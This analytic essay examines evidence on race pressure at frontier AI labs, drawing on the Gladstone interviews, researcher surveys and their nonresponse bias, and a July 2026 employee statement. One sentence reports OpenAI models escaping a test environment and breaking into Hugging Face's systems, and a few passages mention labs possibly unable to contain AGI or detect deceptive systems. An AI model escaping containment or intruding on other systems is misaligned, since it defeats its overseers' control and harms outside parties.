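In the follow-up, the brothers report discussing the risk of losing control of very advanced AI with 12 current or former frontier lab researchers and seeing no noticeable difference between those with a financial interest in a lab and those without. If owning shares strongly shaped what people said in private, shareholders might have sounded more relaxed. But with only 12 people, the brothers could easily have missed a real difference.

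### Race pressure in the Gladstone interviews

The US State Department commissioned Gladstone's first and better-known investigation. Work began in October 2022, according to VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) set out the conclusions in *Defense in Depth* in February 2024. They had spoken with more than 200 people from the American, British and Canadian governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations, the security and computing fields, and frontier labs, so the total doesn't show how many lab employees took part.

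In *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, Perrigo (2024) wrote for TIME that the team behind the report spoke with employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person at an unnamed lab described a lax approach to safety and attributed it to a desire not to slow down work on more powerful systems. Another feared that their lab could not contain an AGI, even though the lab thought one might arrive soon.

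Harris and colleagues attribute the pressure mainly to "an acute competitive dynamic among the frontier AI labs" and secondarily to China. Jeremie Harris gave the same ranking in GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, where he said that the race between the top labs leaves less room for safety measures and that competition between countries makes the problem worse.

That ranking is the interviewers' conclusion, and the individual testimony is less specific. A lab might refuse to slow down because a competitor is close behind, because its investors are impatient, or because its researchers are eager to see whether the next model works. The employee who described the lax approach to safety may have had a rival in mind, but Perrigo does not mention one.

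In several of the interviews, China comes up more as a thief than as a competitor. Harris and Harris recount a running joke at one lab that the lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab", because Chinese spies were probably watching everything it did. Researchers also told them that executives at some top labs had rejected calls for tighter security.

If those executives had mainly wanted to keep China behind, they would have had a strong reason to protect their models, even if that slowed their own work. Their reluctance fits better with a fear of losing time to another American company. Or they may just have underestimated the spies. Harris and Harris think most lab executives do, while the former OpenAI researcher thought the company's leaders knew about the danger and didn't care.

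Some staff took a more national view. During a lab tour, a researcher quietly asked Jeremie Harris to recommend that the government nationalise frontier AI research. Harris and his brother also say that many of their contacts in the labs have come to see AI above all as a national security technology. The researcher may have wanted the United States to win, or the government to end a race between companies. The brothers favour a government-backed project to beat China, so they may have paid special attention to contacts who agreed.

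Other pressure came from within the labs. Many lab insiders doubted that their leaders would act on signs that an AI system was deceiving people, especially under extreme pressure to release new capabilities. Harris and Harris describe a strong temptation to apply a superficial fix and release the model. An engineer pressed by her manager in such a case may not know whether the deadline comes from a competitor's plans, a promise to customers or the manager's own ambition.

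*Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2023) also reports concerns that company lawyers were stopping researchers from mentioning catastrophic risks in their papers. It cites researchers at large technology companies who said that worries about public opinion and regulation heavily influenced decisions about new models and safety. This pressure concerns a company's reputation and may have little to do with a race, though it could hide race pressure from outsiders.

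### What confidentiality did to the interviews

Harris and colleagues did not name the employees they quoted or those employees' companies, which probably made people more willing to talk. According to Jeremie Harris, many feared they would lose their influence over important decisions if they spoke publicly. A former researcher told Harris and his brother that labs were "trying to crack down" on technical staff they suspected of talking to the government.

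Anonymity also makes the accounts difficult to check. Two complaints about unnamed labs could concern the same company, and that company can't answer them in detail. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement may also leave out the most useful facts, such as a launch date or the test a team skipped, because these could identify both the lab and the speaker. General statements about pressure are safer to make, so they are likely to be common even when people know the specifics.

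Jeremie Harris told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for frontier researchers who doubted that their organisations would avoid catastrophe. People with such doubts had more reason to seek out the team than people without them. The interviews are good evidence that some staff at leading labs felt their employers were sacrificing safety for speed, but they can't be used to estimate what share of staff felt this way.

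### Academic interviews and expert panels

Field and colleagues' more recent interviews, from 2025, included 11 current or former frontier lab staff. The researchers recruited participants partly through published papers, so their group was probably less one-sided than Gladstone's, but it was small.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) collects interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked participants how they expected human-level AI to arrive and what mistakes the AI safety community had made. Participants were asked to give their own views rather than defer to others, which is useful because people in the field often repeat respected colleagues' opinions. These questions elicit beliefs about AI, but someone could answer all of them without mentioning their own employer or deadlines.

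Experts outside the labs also see commercial pressure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on a Delphi study, a method that collects expert judgements, usually over several rounds. The study asked 272 international experts about risks including competitive dynamics. One anonymous expert called competition a major factor in chatbots that tell users whatever they want to hear to keep them engaged. This competition is for customers' attention, and a company could feel strong pressure from it without caring who builds AGI first.

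### The Cerebral Valley poll

*What insiders really think about the AI race* (Heath, 2025) reports on an anonymous survey of more than 300 people at the Cerebral Valley AI Summit, an industry conference held in San Francisco in November 2025. Most were founders of AI companies, followed by investors, other industry professionals such as product leaders and engineers, and journalists. The poll was not a survey of lab staff, though some respondents may have worked at frontier labs.

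The organisers asked which startups were worth the hype and where AI progress was heading over the next few years, according to Newcomer's *12 Videos from CVAI*. The "race" in Heath's title therefore refers more to which companies the audience expects to win. Such forecasts don't show whether anyone at a lab feels pressure from rival companies, China or colleagues.

The poll is interesting mainly as evidence about candour, because the organisers noticed that their audience was more restrained when answering anonymously. Respondents expected OpenAI's revenue to grow by only $10 billion in 2026, from a projected $20 billion in 2025. Newcomer contrasts this caution with the confidence of many guests on stage.

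Anonymity may not fully explain the contrast, because speakers at such events often have a company to promote and may have been more optimistic than the audience to begin with. A better test would ask the same people the same question twice, once on stage and once in private. Newcomer's *CVAI London* reports that 57 attendees at a later London edition filled in an anonymous survey, and a majority thought AI was in a bubble but didn't expect it to burst that year. If many people in the industry are more cautious in private, their public talk may exaggerate the urgency they feel.

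### Support for safety practices

In 2023, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked experts what labs should do to develop AGI safely (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023, *New Survey*). The team invited 92 people from labs, academia and civil society, and 51 (55%) responded. It chose invitees for their knowledge of AI safety and governance, but also considered their availability and willingness to take part. It did not try to represent all lab staff.

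Respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do. On average, 85% agreed with each practice and under 5% disagreed. Testing models for dangerous capabilities and having outside auditors examine powerful models before release each had 98% support. Lab staff averaged 1.54 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), compared with 1.36 for civil society experts and 1.16 for academics.

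Lab staff were the most supportive of the three groups, which counts against the idea that people who join labs care less about safety. But all the staff in this sample had relevant safety or governance expertise, and engineers who train models might have answered differently. Of the 33 participants who agreed to be named, 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at Anthropic, and none listed OpenAI as their affiliation.

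The survey measures approval of safety practices, not whether competition allows labs to adopt them. A respondent could agree that labs in general should pause training when they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities, yet oppose a unilateral pause at her own lab. Respondents could also endorse audits without having to accept the delay to a launch, possibly of weeks, that an actual audit could cause.

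Rivalry between labs may help explain which practices were least popular. The three with the lowest average support were notifying other labs before releasing a powerful model, not releasing models far more capable than any that exist, and letting researchers from other labs examine a model before release. Each could require a lab to give up an advantage or share information with a competitor. But average support was positive even for these, and respondents may have had other reasons for rating them lower. They were also lukewarm about notifying governments and affected members of the public, who are not competitors.

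Competition is less of an obstacle to a practice if rivals adopt it together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that six companies, including Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed a White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to safety controls and audits. The accord is better evidence than the 2023 survey of what company leaders will accept when their competitors make the same promise. It doesn't show how the companies' staff feel, or whether the companies will keep to it when a launch is close.

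### An anonymous survey for lab employees

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that works on protections for AI employees. It designed a survey for frontier lab staff, open to any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. AIWI developed the questions with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved them. The core questionnaire takes about five minutes and the extended one about ten. Employees can also book an interview.

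AIWI's survey questions cover the concerns staff could raise, how companies evaluate them, the channels for disclosing them and what stops people from speaking up. The answers could provide good evidence of pressure from managers and colleagues to stay silent. Someone worried about a rushed launch might also mention a rival, although rivalry is not a listed topic. AIWI promised a report, but its survey page still had no results in June 2026.

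AIWI tries to protect respondents in several ways:

- every question is optional, including the name of the employer;
- the survey software does not record internet addresses or use cookies;
- contact details, if people leave them, are stored separately from their answers;
- AIWI advises people to use a personal device and a private network.

Because the survey collects so little information, it is hard to confirm that respondents work at a lab. AIWI recruits through what it calls "verified entry points", which give a first indication of who is answering, but it does not say publicly what they are. It also asks trivial questions that only someone inside the companies should be able to answer, looks for odd patterns in how people move through the survey, and removes contradictory responses afterwards.

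These checks should catch pranksters and most outsiders, but a former employee could pass, and a new recruit might fail a question about the company's routines. The checks may also weaken the promise of anonymity. AIWI says it collects no metadata, but elsewhere on the same page it says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to spot false respondents. The first claim may mean only that AIWI records nothing that could identify a person. A nervous employee who notices the discrepancy might still close the page, and the most nervous employees may be under the most pressure.

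The organisation's name will also affect who responds. Staff who have thought about reporting their employer are more likely to trust a whistleblower group and spend 15 minutes on its survey. Colleagues who think their lab handles concerns well have less reason to take part, and some may fear that answering would look disloyal. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, which removes one reason for respondents to make their employer look better or worse than it is. But even employees who trust the survey software may still worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement.

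## How sampling and wording change the answers

Worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to answer a whistleblower group's survey. This kind of selection can change a result greatly even when the question stays nearly the same. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how an audience at Harvard University estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, a question adapted from the 2023 AI Impacts survey. The audience's median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, compared with a median of 5% among 1,321 AI researchers in 2023.

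People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most researchers. But the Harvard team also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of a blank box, and asked more than two years later. Differences in who answers and how the question is asked can both produce a gap like this, and their effects are often hard to separate afterwards.

### Response rates

The table includes a survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) of scientists who publish on AI, which O’Donovan and colleagues cite for comparison.

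| Survey | Sampling frame | Fieldwork | Responses | Published response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | Half of the authors at NeurIPS and ICML, chosen at random | June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% |
| AI Impacts | Authors at six conferences and journals | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| University College London (UCL) | Authors of AI preprints | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 7.6% |
| Bao and colleagues | Corresponding authors in the Web of Science database | Published in 2025 | 2,352 | 8% |
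| CSET | AI-skilled employees on LinkedIn in six US metropolitan areas | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | Engineers at technology firms and defence contractors; computer science alumni | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% |

The surveys' response rates are not directly comparable. AI Impacts counts everyone who answered at least one question and divides by the number of working email addresses. In 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed 20,066 addresses, 1,607 of which failed, so their 2,778 respondents were 15% of the remaining 18,459. The UCL team counted everyone who started the survey, which was 7,595 of the 99,516 people they emailed (7.6%). Of those who started, 5,318 finished, and the 4,260 whose answers the team analysed were 4.3% of those invited.

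If only completed questionnaires count, the response rates are about 14% for AI Impacts in 2023, 12% for AI Impacts in 2022 and 5% for UCL. This reverses the order of the two AI Impacts surveys because 95% of respondents finished in 2023, compared with 73% in 2022.

CSET has published two response rates for the same survey. Aiken and colleagues reported 4%, which includes partly completed questionnaires; without those, the rate is 3%. CSET's later comparison with RAND gave 1.4%, which implies about 11,700 invitations rather than about 4,000, and CSET did not explain the change. RAND's 1.1% response rate implies about 107,000 invitations.

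Surveys of the general public have the same problem. Pew Research Center reported that 91% of the 5,961 people it sampled from its standing panel answered an August 2024 survey. The response rate fell to 3% when Pew also accounted for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had later dropped out.

### How far nonresponse could move a result

Aiken and colleagues found that 24% of 140 respondents, or about 33 people, felt negative about working on an AI project with DOD funding. With a sample this small, chance alone could shift the figure by about seven points either way. Nonresponse could shift it much further, because nobody knows what the other 3,860 or so invited people thought.

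- If none of them felt negative, the true share would be 33 out of 4,000, or about 1%.
- If all of them did, it would be 3,893 out of 4,000, or about 97%.

Both extremes are implausible, so it is more useful to consider smaller differences in response rates. If people with negative views answered at half the rate of everyone else, each negative response would represent twice as many people as any other response. The 24 negative responses in every 100 would then count as 48, against 76 for the rest, and the true share of negative views would be 48 out of 124, or about 39%. If people with negative views were instead twice as likely to answer, perhaps because they wanted to complain, the true share would be about 14%.

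If people with negative views answered at half the rate of everyone else, that means only about 2% of them answered, compared with about 4% of the others. A few dozen engineers deleting an email could produce that difference. Negative views would be in the majority only if the people who held them answered at less than a third of the rate of everyone else, which seems less likely.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of 15%, and 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. Without any assumption about the people who didn't respond, the true share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 8% to 94%. If people who saw that much risk were twice as likely as others to respond, it would be about 41%.

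Close results are the most easily reversed by differences in response rates. In the same survey, 39% of respondents preferred faster AI progress and 35% preferred slower. If 16% of the invited researchers who wanted faster progress responded, but only 14% of those who wanted slower progress did, then "slower" was the more popular choice among everyone invited. The survey is therefore not reliable evidence of which view was more common.

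### Checks on who answered

Researchers can narrow these ranges by looking for signs that respondents differ from people who didn't respond. Aiken and colleagues compared their respondents with the population they sampled and found a good match on location, employer size and type of work. For example, 19% of respondents worked in New York, compared with 20% of the population, although San Francisco was somewhat underrepresented (32% against 39%).

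Even a perfect match on location and employer size could leave a sample with far too few opponents of DOD work, because neither factor made a significant difference to how respondents felt about that work. Trust in government did make a difference, but LinkedIn profiles don't list it, so CSET had no way to check whether its respondents' level of trust was typical.

The team also varied the invitation. One version left out the words "defense" and "security", and another offered a shorter questionnaire. All versions had response rates between 3% and 4%, which suggests that most people who didn't respond had reasons other than the topic. Aiken and colleagues concluded that industry employees may be hard to survey. Many of them had also just started working from home because of the pandemic.

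But equal response rates do not prove that the same kinds of people answered. Removing "defense" might have attracted a few more critics and put off as many enthusiasts. A better test would compare the *answers* of people who received different invitations, but that would take far more than 160 respondents. CSET also asked people who declined why they had done so. The few who replied said, among other things, that they had no time, had no opinion, felt uncomfortable or had received the survey by mistake.

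AI Impacts had more money for such checks. In 2023, Grace and colleagues offered $50, or an equivalent charitable donation, to a random 5% of the people on their list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. Payment helps because it gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. It may do less to attract a well-paid engineer at a frontier lab, who values 15 minutes of their time at more than $50.

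The team then looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Several groups were underrepresented:

- people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents;
- women were 66% as common;
- researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited;
- people in Asia were 84% as likely.

For most of these groups, the gap probably made little difference to the answers on extinction. Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median of 5%, and highly cited researchers answered much like everyone else. People who had studied in Asia gave a higher median of 10%, so a fuller response from Asia would probably have made the results slightly more pessimistic.

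The shortage of industry respondents is more serious for questions about racing, because those questions mostly concern companies. Grace and colleagues checked whether demographic traits were related to forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive and how good or bad it would be, but not whether they were related to answers about the preferred pace of progress. An industry researcher and a professor could agree on the risk of extinction and still disagree about whether to slow down, because only the industry researcher would be accountable to a manager for a missed launch.

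Another criticism is that the survey attracted people who already cared about AI risk. Katja Grace, who leads the series, responded to this in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and just 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought about them little or very little gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as the whole sample.

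This is good evidence that committed safety advocates did not produce the 5% median, but it can't show that researchers who ignored the email would have given the same answer. Some researchers who had thought little about superhuman machines may have skipped the survey because they find predictions about AI silly.

The 2024 survey offers slight evidence that some people refuse to take part because of their opinions. AI Impacts gave people who didn't want to take part a link to say why. Only 12 used it. Two of them gave reasons that included the consequences they expected from such research, and one consequence mentioned was advocacy for slowing AI progress. If many opponents of a slowdown stayed away for that reason, the survey would overstate support for one, but 12 responses are far too few to tell whether they did.

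Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation. She told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email asking for more work. She suspected that such surveys reach more junior people and those eager to be heard. The citation figures support her point about seniority, though senior respondents gave similar answers. She also pointed out that the top venues for AI ethics are outside the survey's sample. Researchers who publish only at those venues never get an invitation, so reminders and payments can't fix this problem with the sampling frame.

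### The same question in different words

When researchers randomly assign survey respondents to different wordings, nonresponse cannot explain a gap between the groups' answers, because everyone in both groups chose to take part.

In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (machines that outdo people at every task) differed with the wording of the question. Respondents who gave dates for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. This 17-year difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast between 2022 and 2023.

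Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the answers even more. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines that can do every *task*, but 2116 for machines that can do every *occupation*. Together these predictions make little sense, because an occupation is made up of tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap. Before answering the question on occupations, people had considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

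The same survey produced both dates in the same month, so people can quote 2047 to argue that researchers feel urgency or 2116 to argue that they don't.

The effect can be even larger. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes an experiment the institute published in 2023. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it in the form "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was about 750,000 times lower. The participants were college graduates rather than AI researchers, and Grace replies that the effect has been found only once. She adds that someone who thinks the chance is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

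Some changes in wording make little difference. Grace and colleagues gave half their 2023 respondents an extra example of AI safety research, on measuring and reducing bias in AI models, before asking how much priority society should give to such research. The two halves answered almost identically. Judging by this one example, majority support for more safety research doesn't depend on whether respondents are thinking of bias or only of more distant dangers.

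The way a result is reported can also change its meaning. The institute asked its expert panel to predict what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%. The institute first presented this as the probability of the scenario. It corrected the report after criticism, according to a comment on *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. A panellist who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect a quarter of her colleagues to call it rapid. Answers about racing can be misread in the same way, because an engineer who says that most people at her lab want to beat a rival may not want to herself.

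### The dispute over existential risk

The UCL and AI Impacts teams seem to have reached opposite conclusions about existential risk. In UCL's 2024 survey, it was the greatest worry in 3.4% of written answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

The UCL team published its full report, *Visions, values, voices*, in March 2025. Grace compared the two surveys in her reply that October, and the UCL team set out its objections to the AI Impacts survey in a March 2026 paper. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, asking for the probability of extinction treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. They say the format shows very little about how uncertain or divided researchers are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that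 an organisation focused on existential risk runs the series.

Grace agrees that the forecasts are unreliable but gives two reasons for collecting them. People have often claimed that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the answers disprove this. Governments also have to act on some guess about the future, and a guess from thousands of informed people is often better than an unstated one.

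Grace argues that the UCL survey's methods were weaker in most respects than those of the AI Impacts survey. She puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for AI Impacts, and says the UCL team reported no efforts to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. She also objects that the team was not transparent about how it chose whom to survey and that it excluded 20% of completed questionnaires.

Her point about nonresponse is sound, since the UCL team offered no payment and itself assumes some self-selection. The other two objections look weaker since the 2026 paper, which says the team chose invitees at random from researchers whose preprints appeared in four AI subject categories between January 2020 and February 2024. It also says the analysis excluded anyone who had not agreed to the consent form, which probably accounts for the missing 20%.

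UCL's objection about uncertainty is only partly fair. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey could express uncertainty by spreading their probabilities over several outcomes, and 64% gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad ones. But a question that mentions extinction makes people consider it, and many might not have thought of it otherwise.

The results are compatible because AI Impacts asked how likely an outcome is, while UCL asked what worries people *most*. UCL's own data suggest that a gap of this size is normal. Its respondents were about nine times as likely to tick misinformation on a list as to name it as their greatest worry, and about sixteen times as likely for the use of personal data. AI Impacts' 38–51% is eleven to fifteen times UCL's 3.4% for existential risk, which is within that range. The comparison is rough because it mixes two samples and two kinds of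 question, but the gap does not require a large difference of opinion between the two groups.

The 3.4% is also a narrow count, because the UCL team separately coded worries about alignment and control (4.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). AI Impacts, by contrast, asked about severe disempowerment as well as extinction. If none of these answers overlapped, the four UCL codes together would cover 10%, close to the 10.6% for malicious use, the largest single code. But some people who wrote about alignment or safety may have had much smaller problems in mind.

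The UCL figure measures what researchers mainly worry about, so it does not show that they consider extinction unlikely. The AI Impacts figure measures how likely they think extinction is, not whether it is their main worry, and Grace herself says that AI researchers commonly express more concern about other issues.

The low figure for geopolitics in UCL's open question has the same weakness. If the same researchers were asked to estimate the chance of a dangerous race between the two countries, their median answer might well be 30% or more. Newspapers could then report that researchers fear the race, or cite the open question to report that they ignore it.

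### Sponsors and awkward answers

A survey's sponsor can influence which questions the researchers write, who agrees to take part, and what respondents are willing to say. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the AI Impacts survey. Both support work on risks from advanced AI, so critics have asked whether the team had a reason to find alarming results. Grace answers that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, and that much of it, about $100,000, went to paying respondents to reduce bias.

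AI Impacts also has some evidence on whether the sender's affiliation affects the response rate. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different affiliations and logos, including those of the University of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. The response rate before reminders was 8–9% for every combination of logos. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time.

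The invitation to RAND's survey named the sponsor, a Defense Department office. Engineers who object to the military may have ignored the invitation, and those who responded may have softened their criticism out of politeness. Either would make engineers look more comfortable with military AI than they are. But some angry engineers may have responded because they wanted to tell the Pentagon their views, which would have the opposite effect.

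Softened criticism is an example of social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. On questions about racing, the direction of this bias depends on who is asking. A lab employee might stress patriotism to a defence researcher, worry to a safety group and confidence to an investor. Respondents probably underreport the prestige motive most, since few would admit to any of these audiences that they want to be famous for building AGI.

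Anonymity helps people answer honestly, and a list experiment can help more. Suppose a team shows half its respondents four harmless reasons for working at a lab, such as good colleagues and a short commute, and asks only *how many* apply. The other half see the same four plus "I want my team to be the first to build AGI". If the averages are 1.9 and 2.2, the fifth reason applies to about 30% of people, but nobody has revealed whether it applies to them. The method needs large samples, which makes it difficult to use inside a single company.

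### Three ways to ask about a slowdown

AI Impacts' question on the pace of progress left rivalry out, so the answers can't show how much rivalry matters. A team could find out by giving each third of its sample a different version:

1. "Should your employer slow the development of its most capable models, even if no other company does?"
2. "Should your employer slow down if all other frontier labs in the United States slow down by the same amount, but labs in China do not?"
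3. "Should your employer slow down if all frontier labs, including those in China, slow down by the same amount and inspectors can verify it?"

The version in which the employer acts alone measures support for slowing down despite losing customers, investors and reputation. The American version removes the risk of losing to another American lab but leaves the risk of losing to China. The version that includes China comes closest to measuring opinions of the pace itself, which AI Impacts also measured.

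Suppose 20% of American lab staff supported slowing down alone, 35% supported slowing down with other American labs, and 60% supported slowing down with everyone. The 15-point rise would suggest that about 15% of staff oppose slowing alone because of competition between American labs, and the further 25-point rise would suggest that another 25% oppose it because of competition with China. If the figures were 20%, 55% and 60%, commercial rivalry would matter much more than geopolitical rivalry. If all three were about 20%, most staff would like the current pace.

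The gaps would still need careful interpretation. A respondent who fears a Chinese lead may worry about unsafe Chinese systems without wanting an American victory. The promise of inspectors in the last version could itself raise support, so a fourth group should see the American version with inspectors added. Respondents could also take "slow down" to mean smaller training runs, later releases or longer testing. AI Impacts tests its questions by asking people to explain aloud how they understand them, and doing the same with a dozen lab employees would show which of these they have in mind.

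Nonresponse would affect these comparisons less than most of the results above. If worried employees were more likely to answer, they would raise support in all three groups, and the gaps between the groups would probably change less than the percentages. Sample size would matter more. In a survey the size of AI Impacts' 2023 survey, with about 900 people per version, chance would move the gap between two versions by up to about five points. With 100 lab employees per version, it could move the gap by 14 points, enough to hide most of the difference between fear of a competitor in the same city and fear of one in Beijing.

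## What staff have done compared with what they say

No public survey has asked lab staff the three versions of that slowdown question, so their behaviour is the next best evidence. Staff have signed statements, refused military work, moved between labs and resigned. The more they give up by acting, the stronger their preference probably is. Signing a statement takes a few minutes and may lose them some of a manager's goodwill, while resigning can mean losing a salary, unvested shares and sometimes a visa.

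### The July 2026 statement

The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, ask Washington only for the tools to pace automated AI development, so signing means wanting the option to slow down rather than an actual slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

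More people probably signed in July than would have in May, because OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, 867 by name and 267 anonymously. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes headcounts that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn that day, which give a rough share of staff who signed at three of the companies.

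| Employer | First-day signatories | Share of the list | Staff on LinkedIn | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 5,567 | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 10,473 | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 17% | 10,219 (Google DeepMind only) | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | No figure | Unknown |
| Others | 18 | 2% | No figure | Unknown |

The Anthropic share is probably too low because the LinkedIn headcount appears too high. The company had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). If it grew steadily between those dates, it had 4,500 to 4,900 employees in late July, and 11% or 12% of them signed.

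The Google share is probably too high, because some signatories worked in Google Cloud or other parts of the company rather than at Google DeepMind. Meta's 62 signatories are well under 1% of its tens of thousands of employees, but most of those employees don't work on frontier models.

None of these figures is a share of researchers. The *Pacing the Frontier* list includes a recruiter and a public-sector account executive at Anthropic and a content producer at Meta, as well as chief scientists from OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines. thezvi thinks that the organisers concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known names signed.

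The total passed 1,200 on 29 July. The programmer Simon Willison gave it as 1,324 in early August, and *STATEMENT* (Gottheimer, 2026), a congressman's endorsement, put it at more than 1,300 on 4 August. About 86% of those 1,324 people were on the list on the first day. The organisers must have collected most of the names privately, so who signed depended partly on whom they knew.

Roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees did not sign, but that doesn't mean they opposed the text. Some may never have seen it, and others may have thought it too weak. They are like people who don't answer a survey, except that nobody knows how many were invited to sign.

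### What official endorsement does to a signature

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that his company had helped shape the wording. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their employer.

A hypothetical company shows why this makes a signature less informative. Half its staff are seriously worried about the race and half are not.

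- If signing could damage a career, perhaps 10% of the worried half would sign and 1% of the others. Ten out of every eleven signatories (91%) would then be worried.
- If the chief executive has signed too, perhaps 20% of the worried half would sign and 10% of the others. The list is now almost three times as long, but only two thirds of the people on it are worried.

Endorsement by a company's leaders can therefore add names to a list while making each name weaker evidence of that person's own views. It may also explain part of the gap between Anthropic and Google, since Anthropic employees could see their chief executive and several co-founders on the list.

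Signing still carried some risk. Almost a quarter of the first-day signatories withheld their names, perhaps because they feared a manager, a future employer or abuse online. At Meta the chief scientist signed, but on the same day the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A junior engineer at Meta who signed under her own name was contradicting the head of the company, so her signature is probably better evidence of worry than one from Anthropic.

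Critics suspected that large labs ask for safety rules to keep smaller competitors out, though The Next Web notes that this motive has not been established. Employees who own shares would also benefit from such rules. But the statement calls for tools to slow the leading companies, which fits poorly with an attempt to protect their lead.

Seventy signatories added public comments, which are more informative than the signatures. Several describe pressure from the AI race. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he had seen how the pace of AI "puts pressure on labs to cut corners on safety". Jon Wolverton, an engineer at Google, wrote that competition seemed to keep all the labs from doing more than minimal work on catastrophic risks. Swante Scholz, also at Google, worried that his own company was contributing to the race.

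The comments also show that people with very different views supported the same statement. thezvi takes the statement as proof that many lab employees are "terrified". David Clyde, who works on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) at OpenAI, did write that he was "quite afraid" of any path without a negotiated slowdown soon. But Hadfield did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, thought good outcomes were the most likely. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted more of the research directed at safety, not slower research.

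Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, came closest to a geopolitical motive. He wrote that the United States should keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. His colleague Alex Zhao, whose name is on the same list, feared what an arms race with China would make both countries do. Zhao thought that American labs could coordinate fairly easily and that the race with China was the much larger threat.

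### Refusals over military work

In April 2018, Google employees wrote a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to interpret drone footage. They said the company "should not be in the business of war" and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, or 4–5% of the roughly 85,000 people who then worked for Google's parent company. In May, Gizmodo reported that about a dozen employees were resigning over the project.

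Google conceded on the contract in June, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. It also said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

At Google, roughly 300 people signed the letter against Project Maven for every one who resigned. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 31% of the respondents asked about autonomous weapons said that they would resign or threaten to. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because Maven analysed images and did not fire weapons, and Google backed down before most of the signatories had to decide whether to leave. The dozen who resigned are therefore a minimum for the number who would have left if Google had continued.

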